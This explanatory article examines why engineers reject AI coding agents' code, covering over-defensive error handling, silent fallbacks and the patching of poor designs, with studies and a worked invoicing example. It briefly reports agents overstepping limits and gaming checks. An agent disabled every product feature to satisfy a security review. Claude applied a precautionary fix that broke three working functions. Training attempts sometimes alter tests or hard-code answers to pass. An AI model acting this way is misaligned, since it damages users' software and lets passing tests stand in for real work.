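# Why AI coding agents write code that engineers reject

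## How a coding agent changes a codebase and what a reviewer looks for

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model running in a program that lets it read files, edit them and run commands until it judges a task done. Someone describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent makes it in the codebase, the collection of files that make up a piece of software. Most projects have automated tests, and agents often write code that passes them, but experienced engineers still reject much of that code. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the people responsible for the projects would reject roughly half of the passing changes written by agents from 2024 and 2025.

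Engineers who object make two main complaints. Agents do not consider which parts of a codebase matter, so they spend effort guarding against failures that would do little harm. They also copy and extend a poor design where a person would stop and rethink it.

### An example: a small invoicing program

Suppose a print shop bills its customers with a small program that two developers maintain. One function, a named piece of code that does one job whenever other code calls it, records payments. Each time money reaches the shop's account, the function lowers what the customer owes. If it fails to record a payment, a customer who has paid gets a reminder, and the books stay wrong until someone notices.

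The program also has an export script, a short stand-alone piece of code that turns the month's invoices into a spreadsheet for the accountant. One developer runs it by hand once a month, and nobody else runs or edits it. When it breaks, she sees the error on her screen, fixes the cause and runs it again.

The discount rules began as a chain of three if-statements, lines that run only when a condition holds. They took 5 percent off orders above 1,000 euros, 3 percent off for customers of more than five years, and 2 percent off for online orders.

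### One task, from request to final message

A developer now asks an agent to add a 10 percent discount for registered charities. The harness, the program around the model, places that request at the end of a longer text. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's Michael Bolin (2026) explains that Codex puts general instructions, a list of the tools the model may use, and a note of the agent's working folder before the request.

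The model can respond to this text by calling a tool or by writing a message to the user. If it calls a tool, such as a search of the files for some word, the harness runs the search, adds the result to the end of the text and sends all of it back to the model. A message to the user ends the run. A single request can take hundreds of rounds, but the mechanism is simple. In *How coding agents work*, the developer Simon Willison says a basic version takes a few dozen lines of code on top of an existing model.

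For the charity discount, the run might go like this:

1. The model asks for a search for the word "discount". The harness returns the names of two files, the discount rules and their tests.
2. The model asks to read both.
3. It adds a fourth if-statement to the rules, for charities, and writes a new test: a charity with an invoice of 100 euros should pay 90.
4. It runs the tests. The new one passes, but an older one stops with an error, because the customer record in that test has no "charity" field.
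5. It alters the new if-statement so that a customer without the field counts as an ordinary customer, and runs the tests again. All of them pass.
6. It writes a short message about the new discount, and the run ends.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides this kind of work into three phases that blend into one another and repeat: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a run on an ordinary request ends when Claude judges that it has finished or needs more information. In the charity run, that judgement was based on passing tests.

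### What the agent knows about the codebase

The model's only information about this particular program is in the context, the text that the harness keeps extending. The context has a maximum length, and when a long run nears it, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that this may drop detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

In a large codebase, an agent never opens most of the files, so they are not in its context. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a test in which four models hunted for bugs in 100 codebases, found that the median run read between 2.6 and 6.9 percent of the files. The share depended heavily on the size of the codebase. One model read 45 of the 55 files in a small project, while agents read only a few percent of the files in large ones. A narrow request like the charity discount gives an agent even less reason to read other files than a bug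 hunt does. People don't reread a whole codebase before each change either, but the developer who wrote the export script remembers that she is its only user, that she wrote it in an afternoon, and that she never meant it to handle bad data.

An agent normally has no such memory. Each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context, and Anthropic lists two things that carry over: instruction files that people write for the project, and notes that the agent saved in earlier sessions. Claude treats both as context and may not follow them. Claude Code can also look at the project's recent change history, so it can find a reason that somebody recorded there, but not one that the two developers only discussed over lunch.

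### Tests, exceptions and invariants

A test is a small piece of code that runs another piece and checks the result. One test for the invoicing program might record a 200-euro payment against a 200-euro invoice and check that the customer owes nothing. Tests cover only what somebody thought to check. Nobody has written one for a charity placing a 2,000-euro order, so the tests pass whether that customer gets 10 percent off or 15.

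The older test in the charity run stopped because the program raised an exception. A program raises an exception when it cannot continue, and it halts with an error message unless other code catches the exception and handles it. The agent avoided the error by adding a fallback, which is code that uses a default value or another method when the intended operation fails. Here, the fallback treated a missing field as "no discount". Hardening is the general practice of adding checks, error handling and fallbacks so that code survives unexpected conditions. A lot of code needs it, including the function that records payments.

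The value of this fallback depends on whether a real customer record can lack the field, which the tests do not show. If the program fills in the field whenever it creates a customer, the case never occurs, and the real fault was an out-of-date test. A condition that the program guarantees in this way is called an invariant, and later code does not need to check it. The fallback would also hide a future bug that created customers without the field. The program would charge charities the full price without reporting an error, whereas an exception would expose the bug on the first invoice. For stored data and core parts of a system, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) argues in *The Coming Loop* that the right fix is to make the malformed record impossible to write.

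### Refactoring and technical debt

Refactoring means changing the structure of code without changing what it does. A developer at the print shop could refactor the discount chain into a table with one row per rule and one function that controls how the rules combine. Every invoice would come out the same. The refactor might take a morning, while adding a fourth if-statement takes a minute.

The one-minute change is often the right choice. But if the shop keeps adding discounts, someone has to work out again, for each new one, which rules overlap and in what order they apply. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work created later by choosing a design that was quicker or easier at the time.

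### What a reviewer asks

The agent's work reaches the other developer as a pull request, a proposal to merge a change into the shared codebase. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes the usual stages: the author proposes the change, tests and other automated checks run on it, colleagues comment on it line by line, the author revises it, and somebody merges it. A maintainer, someone responsible for the codebase, decides which changes go in.

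Google requires three approvals for a code change, according to the code review chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, though one person can often give all three. Another engineer confirms that the code does what its author claims and that a reader can understand it. Someone who knows the programming language well checks that the code follows the company's conventions. An owner of that part of the codebase decides whether the change belongs there, with questions such as "Will this code be easy or difficult to maintain?" Google cares more about whether a change will stay understandable as the codebase grows than about catching errors, on the grounds that people read code many more times than they write it.

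Google's public guide for reviewers, *What to look for in a code review*, puts overall design first: whether the change belongs in this codebase, whether it fits the rest of the system, and whether now is a good time to add it. The guide also warns against over-engineering, meaning code that is more general than it has to be or that does things the system does not need yet. Reviewers should push authors to solve the problem they have today and leave speculative problems until they arise.

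In the pull request for the charity discount, the reviewer sees a few changed lines and passing tests. She may ask whether the program needs the fallback at all, since every customer record has the field. She may also ask whether a chain written for three if-statements still suits a fourth, and what happens to a charity with a large order. She will probably wonder whether the next person could add a discount without breaking this one. She could answer all of these questions in the agent's favour and merge the change as it is.

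Error handling is still not bad in itself, and Willison's *Writing code is cheap now* lists handling errors gracefully as one quality of good code, along with being simple and minimal and having a design that leaves room for later changes. Reviewers also shouldn't reject code on taste. Google tells them to suggest an alternative only if it improves comprehension or function, and to approve a change that makes the codebase better even if it is imperfect. Correctness also takes up a large part of reviews. *Understanding Dominant Themes in Reviewing Agentic AI-authored Code* (2026) covers about 19,000 review comments on agent-written pull requests. Of these comments, 38.5 percent concerned correctness, logic and features, and 14 percent asked for restructuring, simplification or the removal of redundant code. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the comments.

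### Code that passes and still falls short

*Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether code is maintainable as well as working. It uses 21 small C++ codebases, each with hidden tests of behaviour and a separate hidden check of structure. In one task, the agent has to extend a function that adds two whole numbers so that it also handles two kinds of decimal number, and then very large whole numbers. In 17 of the 23 combinations of model and set-up tested, the agent wrote a separate copy of the function for each kind of number. C++ also allows a single general definition that covers every kind, including any needed later. Both versions pass all the behaviour tests, but the copies fail the structural check because each further kind of number requires another copy.

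Some reviewers would reasonably accept four one-line functions, because the structural check reflects only one defensible opinion about design. Across the whole benchmark, 64 of 483 outcomes passed every behavioural test but failed the structural check. Another 36.2 percent passed both, so about a quarter of the code that worked failed on structure. That share is not an estimate for everyday programming, because Zhu and colleagues designed each task to offer a tempting shortcut.

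Companies also use tests much earlier, when they train the model. In reinforcement learning, the company has a model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains how a lab can turn real software changes into such tasks. The lab takes a project as it stood before a past change and gives the model a description of what to do. It keeps the task only if the tests for the new behaviour fail on the old code and pass with the original change, and tests that passed before still pass. The score is usually one if the model's finished code passes every hidden test and zero otherwise, which *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the standard recipe. Under that rule, adding a fourth if-statement earns the same score as redesigning the discount rules, as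 long as both pass. One theory attributes agents' heavy hardening to this kind of training. Labs also use other signals. Reflection AI has a second model inspect passing attempts for cheating, such as altered tests or hard-coded answers, though a maintainer checks for much more. OpenAI (2025) described training the model behind an early version of Codex to mirror human style and pull request preferences, as well as to run tests until they pass.

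## The complaint that agents cannot tell which code matters

Armin Ronacher, who created the widely used Python web development tools Flask and Jinja, gave one of the fullest statements of this complaint in June 2026. He relies heavily on coding agents himself. In *A Year Of Vibes*, Ronacher (2025) recalled announcing in June 2025 that he now used Claude Code "almost entirely hands-off". That September, he estimated that AI had written more than 90 percent of one component at his new company. Willison (2025) found this notable because such figures had mostly come from people selling AI tools.

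A year after that announcement, Ronacher complained that what models write without his attention is usually "too defensive, too complex, too local in its reasoning". By "local" he means that when something fails in one place, the model adds a defence there. Suppose one stored payment in the print shop's program has no amount, so the monthly report stops with an exception. An agent that looks only at the report will make it count a missing amount as zero. The reminder letters and the tax summary use the same record, so they need checks too. A developer could instead correct the record and make the program refuse to store a payment without an amount, an invariant that would make all three checks unnecessary.

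Ronacher finds that models rarely arrive at that kind of design, even with a lot of steering. When he does get one, they still write code to handle errors that the design makes impossible.

He worries more about loops, in which the harness restarts an agent that says it is finished, perhaps with a new message or a fresh context, until some other check accepts the result. He argues that if every pass adds a small defence, the system gets harder to understand "while appearing more robust". At the print shop, one pass might count the missing amount as zero. If the totals then no longer match the bank statement, the next pass might allow a small difference between them. After a few more passes, nobody could tell which differences are real.

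Ronacher offers this as his own experience and did not count defences per pass. He also thought that hands-off agents were producing worse code than he had got the previous autumn, "at least for my taste". By then he was using a newer model and it was working unattended for thirty minutes or more, so either change, or both, could explain the difference he saw. He likes loops for translating a program into another language, speed experiments and security scans. Most of that work either transforms existing code or produces code that nobody plans to keep.

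### Whether Ronacher changed his mind

In September 2025, Ronacher complained that agents build abstractions "completely inappropriate for the scale of the problem", a line jsr6720 quotes in *real take on the 90% AI coding hype*. A year later, he let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra work on a modified version of Python for 35 hours, with no oversight and full control over how it organised the work (Ronacher, 2026, *Astra for Coding*). It added a net 75,000 lines of code at a cost of about $1,200, and he found nothing of value in the result.

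In the September post, Ronacher objected mainly to code so compressed that he could not read it. He neither repeated nor withdrew the June complaint. Agents write many small scripts that run once, to edit a file or check a fact, and Astra writes these very densely. He found the same style in tests it had saved to the codebase, which lacked normal spacing and indentation. Elsewhere it referred to functions by their position in a list, such as number 6 or number 8, instead of by name. One function began as a test helper, but other parts of the program came to depend on it.

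The symptom had changed from excess checks to unreadable code, but he was still describing an agent that does not distinguish code people will keep from code that runs once. He guesses that training rewards short tool calls. He calls the way he prompted the 35-hour run stupid, but he saw the same habits in ordinary work with Astra. He concedes that such code might be good in a codebase that only agents will read.

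### The remark about fear of exceptions

In June Ronacher also repeated a phrase from Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI. Karpathy (2025) had written on X that language models "are mortally terrified of exceptions, in any infinitesimally likely case". He attributed this to something in their reinforcement learning but did not claim to know what.

With the remark, he posted a picture of a function that divides one number by another, with far more checks and cautious log messages than it needs. The function was a joke, so it is not evidence of how agents write code. Some readers on Hacker News debated it as real output, in a thread reproduced on the site frontpage, until Karpathy explained there that the code was exaggerated to illustrate his point. He linked to the ChatGPT conversation behind it, and according to another commenter, ChatGPT's reply began by calling the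 request a "perfect setup for satire".

Karpathy gave a more useful account later that month, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had just released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that show learners every step of building a small chatbot. The models he tried kept adding try-catch statements, which run some code and switch to other code if it raises an exception. "They keep trying to make a production code base", he said, but his code rested on assumptions he was happy to leave unchecked. He decided the agents were not worth using for most of the project.

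Karpathy let models write some of the code that generates a report, because it was not "mission-critical". He also used them to translate a component into a language he knew less well, where he had tests and a version he fully understood. He was deciding how much care each part needed, while in his account the models applied the standards of a commercial product to every part. This was a single unusual project with the models of autumn 2025.

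Other developers in the Hacker News thread recognised the habit. One said that a tenth of his instruction file for Claude was about not hiding exceptions. Willison disliked such code because it fills up with branches that have never run. A few disagreed. One had the problem with Claude but never with GPT-5, and another thought heavy checking was right for aircraft or medical software.

### Three examples of unnecessary or harmful checks

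Suppose an agent writes this function for the invoicing program, to look up what a customer owes:

```
def amount_owed(customer):
    try:
        return database.lookup(customer, "owed")
    except Exception:
        log.warning("Lookup failed, using 0")
        return 0
```

If the database is unreachable, the function returns 0, as it does for a customer who has paid everything. The rest of the program handles both cases the same way, so a customer who owes 4,000 euros gets no reminder. If the developer had misspelled "owed", every lookup would fail and every customer would seem to have paid, yet the program would keep running and might pass many of its tests. Without the try-catch, the misspelling would stop the program the first time anyone ran it. The fallback does log a warning, which helps if somebody reads it.

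Carrying on after an error is sometimes right. One Hacker News commenter gave the example of copying files from a failing disk, where it makes sense to skip an unreadable file and save the rest. Another replied that the function that reads a single file should still raise an exception, and that the code that loops over the files should catch it and note which file it skipped. It is clear in the loop that one lost file is tolerable, but a programmer can't tell from inside a function that looks up a debt what the rest of the program will do with a 0.

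The programmer BorisTheBrave, in *Good Software Doesn’t Double Check*, starts with a smaller case in which an agent needs a height from a program's settings. The agent's code first checks that the settings contain a "config" section, that this section contains a height, and that the height is a whole number. He says the checks are hard to read and often achieve little more than a nicer error message.

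These checks can also make a program easier to break. Each one depends on an assumption about the settings, and nothing keeps those assumptions consistent. If a developer later allows heights such as 12.5 and updates four of five checks, the fifth will reject a setting that the rest of the program accepts. BorisTheBrave advises establishing a fact once and then relying on it. He does this with strict static typing, where the programmer declares what kind of value each variable holds and a tool looks for violations before the program runs.

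People make this mistake too. At one of his previous jobs, each team's service had its own rule for retrying failed requests. If one service calls a second up to three times, and the second calls a third up to three times for each of those requests, the user waits through nine failures before seeing an error. Sometimes he and his colleagues waited an hour to learn that something was down.

Entropic Thoughts' *LLMs and almost good code* gives an example from paid work. The author asked a leading model for a routine change, which came to just over 200 lines, including a 24-line function that makes text from a user safe to put in an HTTP header, one of the lines of information sent with a web page or request. The text needs some check, because otherwise an attacker could insert their own headers.

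The function first removes unprintable characters, which are those with codes below 32 and one other. It then turns slashes into underscores and replaces most remaining characters that aren't unaccented letters or digits with a percent sign and a two-digit code in base 16. The model added a step that puts a zero in front of one-digit codes, which are those below 16. That step never does anything because the function has already removed every character with a code below 32.

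The author read the function, checked its tests and accepted it. An automated check then showed that no test ran the padding step, and the author found that no test could run it. A rewrite using an existing encoding function removed 15 lines, about 8 percent of the whole change. The author guesses from this that leading models make easy changes about 10 percent more complicated than necessary.

One function is weak evidence for that figure. Most of the saving came from replacing the model's own encoder with a library function, and the padding step accounts for very little of it. The author concedes that the original was better in one way, because the replacement encodes some characters unnecessarily. One could also argue for keeping the padding, because without it the encoder works only if the filter runs first, and a later developer might not know that.

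The author was also relaxed about the code because poor code in a small, self-contained place does little harm, since someone can replace it without touching anything else. "Apprentice-level programmers worry equally about code quality everywhere", the author writes. This remark was about people, but it fits the complaint about agents very well. It also fits reviewers who fight over every needless line in a self-contained function.

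### When a guard is worth its cost

An experienced engineer who leaves the export script unprotected is making a rough cost-benefit judgement, usually without writing anything down. A guard, meaning any added check, fallback or error handler, is worth having when

chance of the failure × loss the guard averts > cost of writing, reading and maintaining the guard.

Suppose that recording payments and exporting invoices each have a 1 percent chance of failing in a given month, and that a guard on either costs $20 a month in developers' time. If a payment failure would cost the shop $50,000 and the guard would prevent the whole loss, the guard saves $500 a month on average, which easily justifies the $20. If the export fails, the developer loses a few minutes, worth say $10, so a guard there saves an average of 10 cents a month.

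These figures are made up, but the two cases differ so much that better estimates would hardly change the conclusion. The payment guard would pay for itself even if the failure happened only once in 200 years. The export guard would lose money even if the script failed every month, because a $10 loss is less than the guard's $20 cost. If a failure has a 1 percent chance of happening, a guard breaks even when that failure would cost $2,000.

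Coding agents do lower the cost of adding a guard. As Willison points out, engineers decide hundreds of times a day whether something, such as a test for an unusual case, is worth the time, and agents have greatly reduced the time it takes to type the code. More guards should therefore be worth adding than before. But someone still has to read each guard and keep it working when the surrounding code changes. If an agent cut the upkeep from $20 to $5 a month, the break-even loss would fall from $2,000 to $500, and the export script's loss would still be far below that.

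Adding a guard can also break working code. In *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered*, Meiklejohn (2026) describes a bug in one of the functions that copy data into his program from other services. Claude applied a fix to that function and then, as a precaution, to three similar functions that had been working. This left all four functions broken.

The rule counts the loss that a guard averts, which can be negative for a silent fallback. The function that returns 0 when it cannot look up a debt is an example, again assuming that the lookup fails in 1 percent of months. If the program stops with an error, a developer spends an hour on it, which costs $100. If it returns 0, reminders don't go out and the shop loses $3,000 in unpaid invoices before anyone notices. The fallback adds $2,900 to the loss from each failure, an average of $29 a month on top of its upkeep, so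 the shop would be better off with no guard.

### Error handling written before anyone has seen the errors

Applying the rule means estimating how likely a failure is, which nobody can do well before the feature has run. Some engineers who review agents' work complain that agents add error handling too early. An agent asked for a large feature will often build every layer at once, from the database to the screen, and put error handling in each. Nothing has failed at that point, so the agent is guessing which errors might occur.

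For each handler, the reviewer then has to find out whether the error can occur, where it would come from, what the program would record and what the user would see. In a large pull request, this can take longer than reviewing the feature. A needless handler is easy to delete from a small change, but harder to remove after an agent has repeated it in every layer and other code depends on it.

These engineers prefer to start with a thin version that works from end to end. For the charity discount, that could mean one charity, one invoice and the right total on the page. They run it, see what goes wrong and write error handling for that. This approach suits the export script. It is risky for recording payments, where the first failure they see might be the $50,000 one, so the likely loss should determine how long they wait before writing error handling.

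### Flaws that models can explain but do not raise

If agents give everything the same weight, they should also leave important things unprotected. Merz (2026), a programmer who now generates all of his code with AI because his employer expects it, describes this problem with tests in *AI usage generates a fragile codebase*. He often sees agents write many tests for functions that only store or return a value, but he says they miss "the things that matter to humans", for example by testing the program for only one type of user.

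*The Bug That Shipped* (KatanaLarp, 2026), an article first posted on X, reports an experiment in which five models from early 2026 wrote code for ten common tasks and then reviewed their own work, in more than 3,000 trials. Each task made a different flaw likely. In open-ended reviews, the models fairly reliably caught mistakes in the code itself, such as wrong logic. They caught flaws that do little harm on a developer's own machine but a lot of harm on a busy service only 13 percent of the time. When asked directly about the dangerous situation, they explained the flaw every time.

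One task called for a function that retries a request when another company's service, such as a payment provider, stops responding. The models' code waited one second before the first retry, then two, then four. This gives the other service time to recover, but every copy of the program waits the same amount of time. If a thousand copies fail at once, they all retry at once and may bring the service down again. The standard fix is to make each wait slightly random. In open-ended reviews, one model noticed the problem 63 percent of the time and another only 4 percent. When asked what would happen if 1,000 clients called at once, all five models described the failure and recommended the fix.

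Another task was to write a program that runs jobs on a schedule. Without being asked, the models added a lock to stop two parts of the program from changing the list of jobs at once. The lock does nothing if a company runs two copies of the program, which is common for busy services. Both copies would then run every job and could charge customers twice, which is a greater danger than the one the lock prevents. Four of the five models never mentioned this problem in review, and the fifth mentioned it 8 percent of the time.

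KatanaLarp concludes that the models have the knowledge but do not mention it unless asked. Their answers to the direct questions support the claim that they have the knowledge, although a question about 1,000 clients reveals most of the answer. KatanaLarp accepts that a targeted question will always find more than a general one. The article compares the models with an experienced engineer who would spot the missing randomness at once, but no engineers took part in the experiment.

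How serious these flaws are also depends on facts outside the code. In a third task, the models exported a database table by loading all of it into memory, which would crash most servers if the table had 500 million rows. The print shop's export script could load its whole table this way for decades without trouble. KatanaLarp says that a side project with ten users would not have these problems, and that nobody had asked the models about deployment. Without information about the number of users and the amount of data, a model cannot tell whether such a flaw is serious, though it could request that information.

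### Do agents lack a sense of importance?

All of these authors saw code they disliked, and several saw the same habit many times. They or their readers explain this by saying that agents have no sense of what matters. If that is right, an agent would guard the export script about as heavily as the payment function even after someone told it how much harm a failure in each would do. None of these authors tested this, although it would be easy to give an agent both pieces of code, with and without that information, and compare the checks it adds.

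Agents may lack information about how much a failure would matter. Nothing in the export script shows that one person runs it once a month and can easily run it again. Without that information, an agent might sensibly assume that the stakes are high. DAPLab's *9 critical failure patterns of coding agents* (2026), a study of AI-built applications by a Columbia University group, describes a related gap between people, who ask for changes based on what they see on the screen, and agents, which work from the code.

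Engineers can also leave what matters out of a request. Willison (2026) quotes a game developer whose team asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review. Astra switched off every feature of their product. It "made the insecure things secure by turning them off" and marked them to be turned on again after the fixes, so this may have been a temporary step. But any engineer would have known without being told that the product had to keep working.

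Missing information about costs does not explain every case. Ronacher's models could have learned from the codebase that its design ruled out the errors they handled. In the header function, the filter and the useless padding step were a few lines apart. Knowing the function's value to the company would not have shown the model that the padding could never run. The model needed to work out which characters remained after the filter, and the author had missed that too until the automated check failed.

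## The complaint that agents extend a poor design instead of rethinking it

Engineers also complain that agents build on whatever design they find, even where a person would stop and replace it. In *Agentic Debt*, Neil Kakkar describes asking Claude for a simple feature in his second week at a startup called Tano and seeing no change on his screen. Three places in the codebase held almost the same code for slightly different screens, and Claude had edited one he didn't know about. Kakkar merged the three and deleted about 2,000 lines that were only a few weeks old. The agent then built the feature on its first attempt.

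Kakkar calls this "agentic debt", because nobody had consciously chosen to have three versions. The clean-up probably helped, but by then he had also learned his way around the code and could tell the agent where to work, which might have been enough on its own.

### Piled-up guesses and half a dozen similar pages

*Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a diary on a New York University computer science site, describes an agent that kept patching a method it knew was inadequate. The author was working mostly with Claude Code on a program that analyses code in a specialised language. The program had to tell whether a word named a variable, a theorem or a definition. Claude used regular expressions, which match text by its spelling, but a word's spelling doesn't show which of these it names. According to the author, Claude recognised this but added more guesses, such as that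 any word with fewer than three characters must be a variable.

The author calls this "close the issue" mode, in which the agent looks for the smallest patch that passes the current tests. When asked, Claude could sometimes identify a bug's root cause, but then often said that fixing it was a lot of work and that it preferred a simpler fix further down the program. But once the author outlined a better approach, Claude implemented it efficiently. The author still thinks the project would have taken a month without agents, possibly with more bugs.

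Guidance worked less well for Dave Anderson, who wrote the networking program MetalLB. In *Some thoughts on LLM coding*, he describes using an LLM to build a private website for sorting and captioning images, piece by piece, in Django, a Python toolkit for websites. He ended up with half a dozen functions, one per page, that all did nearly the same thing. They fetched records from a database, added some information, displayed the result and processed a form. Each function made sense by itself, but the model arranged the steps a little differently every time, which hid how much the functions had in common.

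He asked the model to refactor them a couple of times, without success. It also struggled with the Django feature that suits this situation, even after he gave it directions and documentation. He did the work himself in under an hour, and the new version was a tenth of the size. After that, the next half dozen pages were trivial to write by hand.

Agents do refactor in other projects. *Agentic Refactoring* (2025) found that 36.6 percent of agents' refactorings were in commits (saved sets of changes) whose descriptions did not mention refactoring. Low-level edits made up a slightly larger share of agents' refactorings than of people's. The study recommends that developers find the parts of a system that need restructuring and let agents do the mechanical work. That division of labour worked for the diary's author, but Anderson's model failed even after he had diagnosed the problem.

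### How a patch becomes a precedent

The critics' explanations combine into one mechanism. Suppose the print shop's developer asks for a student discount a month after an agent added the charity discount.

1. A new session begins. The agent searches for "discount" and reads the rules and their tests, but little else.
2. It finds four if-statements and a fallback for customers without a "charity" field. Nothing in the file explains that somebody wrote the chain for three rules, or that the fallback is there only because an old test was out of date.
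3. The agent takes both for deliberate choices. It adds a fifth if-statement with a similar fallback, and the tests pass.
4. The next session finds five if-statements and two fallbacks, which look even more like the way this program is supposed to work.

Mario Zechner, who created the agent framework Pi, argues in *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (2026) that agents' decisions are "always local" because agents never see the whole codebase or all the earlier decisions. He also says that the larger a codebase is, the less of the relevant code an agent's search will find, whichever search tool it uses. An agent that misses a suitable function writes another one, which makes the codebase larger and the next search worse.

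Chesterton's fence is the principle that you should not remove a fence until you know why someone put it up. The unsigned post *Chesterton's Thicket, an LLM code anti pattern* argues that agents follow this principle but almost never know why anything is there, so they keep everything. When a developer replaces a feature she added yesterday, for example, the agent adds code to keep supporting the old one. Restrictions that never mattered pile up, every later change has to work around them, and finding out which ones are safe to remove takes an enormous amount of work.

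Chesterton's fence, the principle that you shouldn't remove something until you know why it is there, is good advice for people. *Chesterton's Fence is no more* (2025) says that the principle has prevented failures in live systems, but that it assumes colleagues wrote sensible code for a reason, and AI-generated code undermines that assumption. An agent that ignored the principle could do more damage than one that extends a poor design, for example by deleting an odd-looking check that stops a shop from recording a payment twice. An agent would do better if it knew the reasons behind the existing code. *The Intent Debt* (Osmani, 2026) uses "intent debt" to mean goals, constraints and reasons that nobody has written down, and says it is the one kind of debt that agents cannot reduce for their users.

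Developers worked out this explanation after seeing the results. None of them compared the same request in a tidy and an untidy codebase, as researchers at ETH Zurich later did in an experiment.

### Reading the code is not enough

In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents duplicate code only because they have not seen it, in which case they would reuse whatever they had read. The test used 75 chains of five tasks in established Python libraries. Each task began a new session, but the agent's code from earlier tasks stayed in place. Each task had a model solution that called certain existing functions, some from the library and some that the agent had written earlier. The researchers checked which of these functions the agent read and which it used.

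The results for the library's own code fit Zechner's account. Across eight combinations of model and harness, agents read an average of 83.6 percent of the relevant library functions in the first task and 35.4 percent in the fifth. They read almost all of their own earlier functions in every task, but the share they reused fell from 83.9 percent in the second task to 69.1 percent in the fifth. After five tasks, 50.8 percent of the chains contained at least one function that repeated most of an existing function's logic, up from 13.8 percent after the first. The share of tests that passed hardly changed.

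Ma and colleagues counted a function as read if the agent had opened even one line of it, so some of these readings may have been superficial. But when they put the full source of the earlier work into one model's instructions, the model reused 29.2 percent of its own functions, about the same as with no information about them. A short list of the functions and what they did raised that to 67.8 percent. The list came with encouragement to reuse them, and the full source did not, so the encouragement may explain part of the increase.

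Kakkar had made a similar argument about giving agents a larger context. A model that can see all three near-copies still has to work out which one is right, or whether they differ for good reasons.

### What ten discounts cost

Suppose adding the first discount takes 1 hour, and each later one takes half an hour longer than the last because there are more rules to check it against. Moving the rules into a table takes 6 hours, and each discount after that takes 1 hour. The table below gives these invented figures in hours.

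| Discount | Patch | Redesign plus this discount | Total so far, always patching | Total so far, redesigning after the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 3rd | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 4th | 2.5 | 7 | 7 | 11.5 |
| 6th | 3.5 | 7 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| 10th | 5.5 | 7 | 32.5 | 17.5 |

Ten patches take 32.5 hours. If the shop redesigns after the third patch, it spends 4.5 hours on the first three patches, 6 on the redesign and 7 on the other seven discounts, or 17.5 hours in total.

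Yet patching takes less time on every task. Even the tenth patch takes 5.5 hours, against 7 for a redesign plus the tenth discount. If people judge an agent one task at a time, it will never redesign during these ten tasks, however well it estimates the hours. Redesigning would not be faster until the fourteenth discount, after 52 hours of patching. Training that scores only each task's tests also judges an agent one task at a time.

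Patching can still be right, because a redesign after the third discount takes 6 hours and doesn't make up that time until the sixth. If the shop never adds a fourth, those hours are wasted. Someone has to guess how many discounts the shop will want, which depends on the owner's plans and not on the code. Kakkar admits he has no good rule for when to stop and clean up, and thinks building quickly at first was probably right for Tano.

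Agents may also change how long patches and redesigns take. *Every bug report is now a patch-or-redesign decision* (2026) argues that making the smallest possible patch is a habit from a time when an engineer might need a day to understand the code and minutes to type the fix. An agent can now read the whole subsystem. If that cut the redesign to 1 hour and left the patches as they were, a redesign plus the fourth discount would take 2 hours and the patch 2.5, so redesigning would be faster even on a single task. But agents speed up patches as well. If everything took a tenth of the time, patching would still be faster at each of the ten steps.

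### Whether later agents have more trouble

The extra half hour per patch is the most important assumption, because if the time per patch did not grow, redesigning would never be worth the time it takes. Nobody has measured this increase for a case like the discounts, but two experiments tested whether agents do worse on code that agents wrote.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of some functions from real projects and had agents write new ones. They kept the versions that passed the projects' existing tests. An agent then worked on a further task, starting from either the agent's version or the human original. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, it succeeded less often when it started from the agent's version, by up to 13.1 percentage points.

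Standard complexity measures mostly failed to explain the gap. Small differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors predicted the gap better. Critics of excess hardening complain about these same parts of the code, but the finding does not show that there were too many checks.

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on sequences of three real changes. Agents attempted each later task twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. Their success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower on their own code. However, two-thirds of the codebases the agents had produced already failed a test from an earlier task. The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and did not already solve the next task.

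This is evidence against the strongest version of the complaint, because most of the trouble came from bugs the agents had left behind, not from awkward but working code. The gap Patel and colleagues found could have a similar cause, if the agents' input checks behaved differently in cases the tests missed. But the changes Pan and colleagues studied were typically small, with a median of 17 lines in the developers' version, and each sequence had only three changes. In the discount example, the third patch takes just one hour longer than the first. SlopCodeBench, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs, is a better test of slow decline in code quality.

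Neither experiment measured how a poor design harms the people who work with it. Kakkar merged the three screens because he could not keep track of them, and Anderson felt he was becoming dependent on the model to change his own program.

### Do people do the same under deadlines?

Human developers accumulated this kind of debt long before agents arrived. Research from 2019, cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), found that developers wasted an average of 23 percent of their time on technical debt. Zechner says that agents produce "the exact same mess" as large companies, where the pain is spread over so many people that no one feels enough of it to fix the cause. *Chesterton's Thicket* also compares agents to big organisations where staff change and finding out the reason for anything takes a lot of effort.

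Models may have learned the habit from people. The diary's author suspects that models learned to patch from code that developers wrote under tight deadlines. The author also had little time, having taken over the project too late to learn the existing tools for analysing the language. Culbreth argues that models learned people's preference for solving problems by adding things. Models can condense something when told to, but a person first has to realise that it would be better smaller.

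Zechner says that two people with agents can reach in weeks a level of complexity that takes companies years. Willison (2026), in his own *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down*, agrees that changes people would once have considered over weeks now arrive in hours. He is less convinced by Zechner's advice to write the main design by hand.

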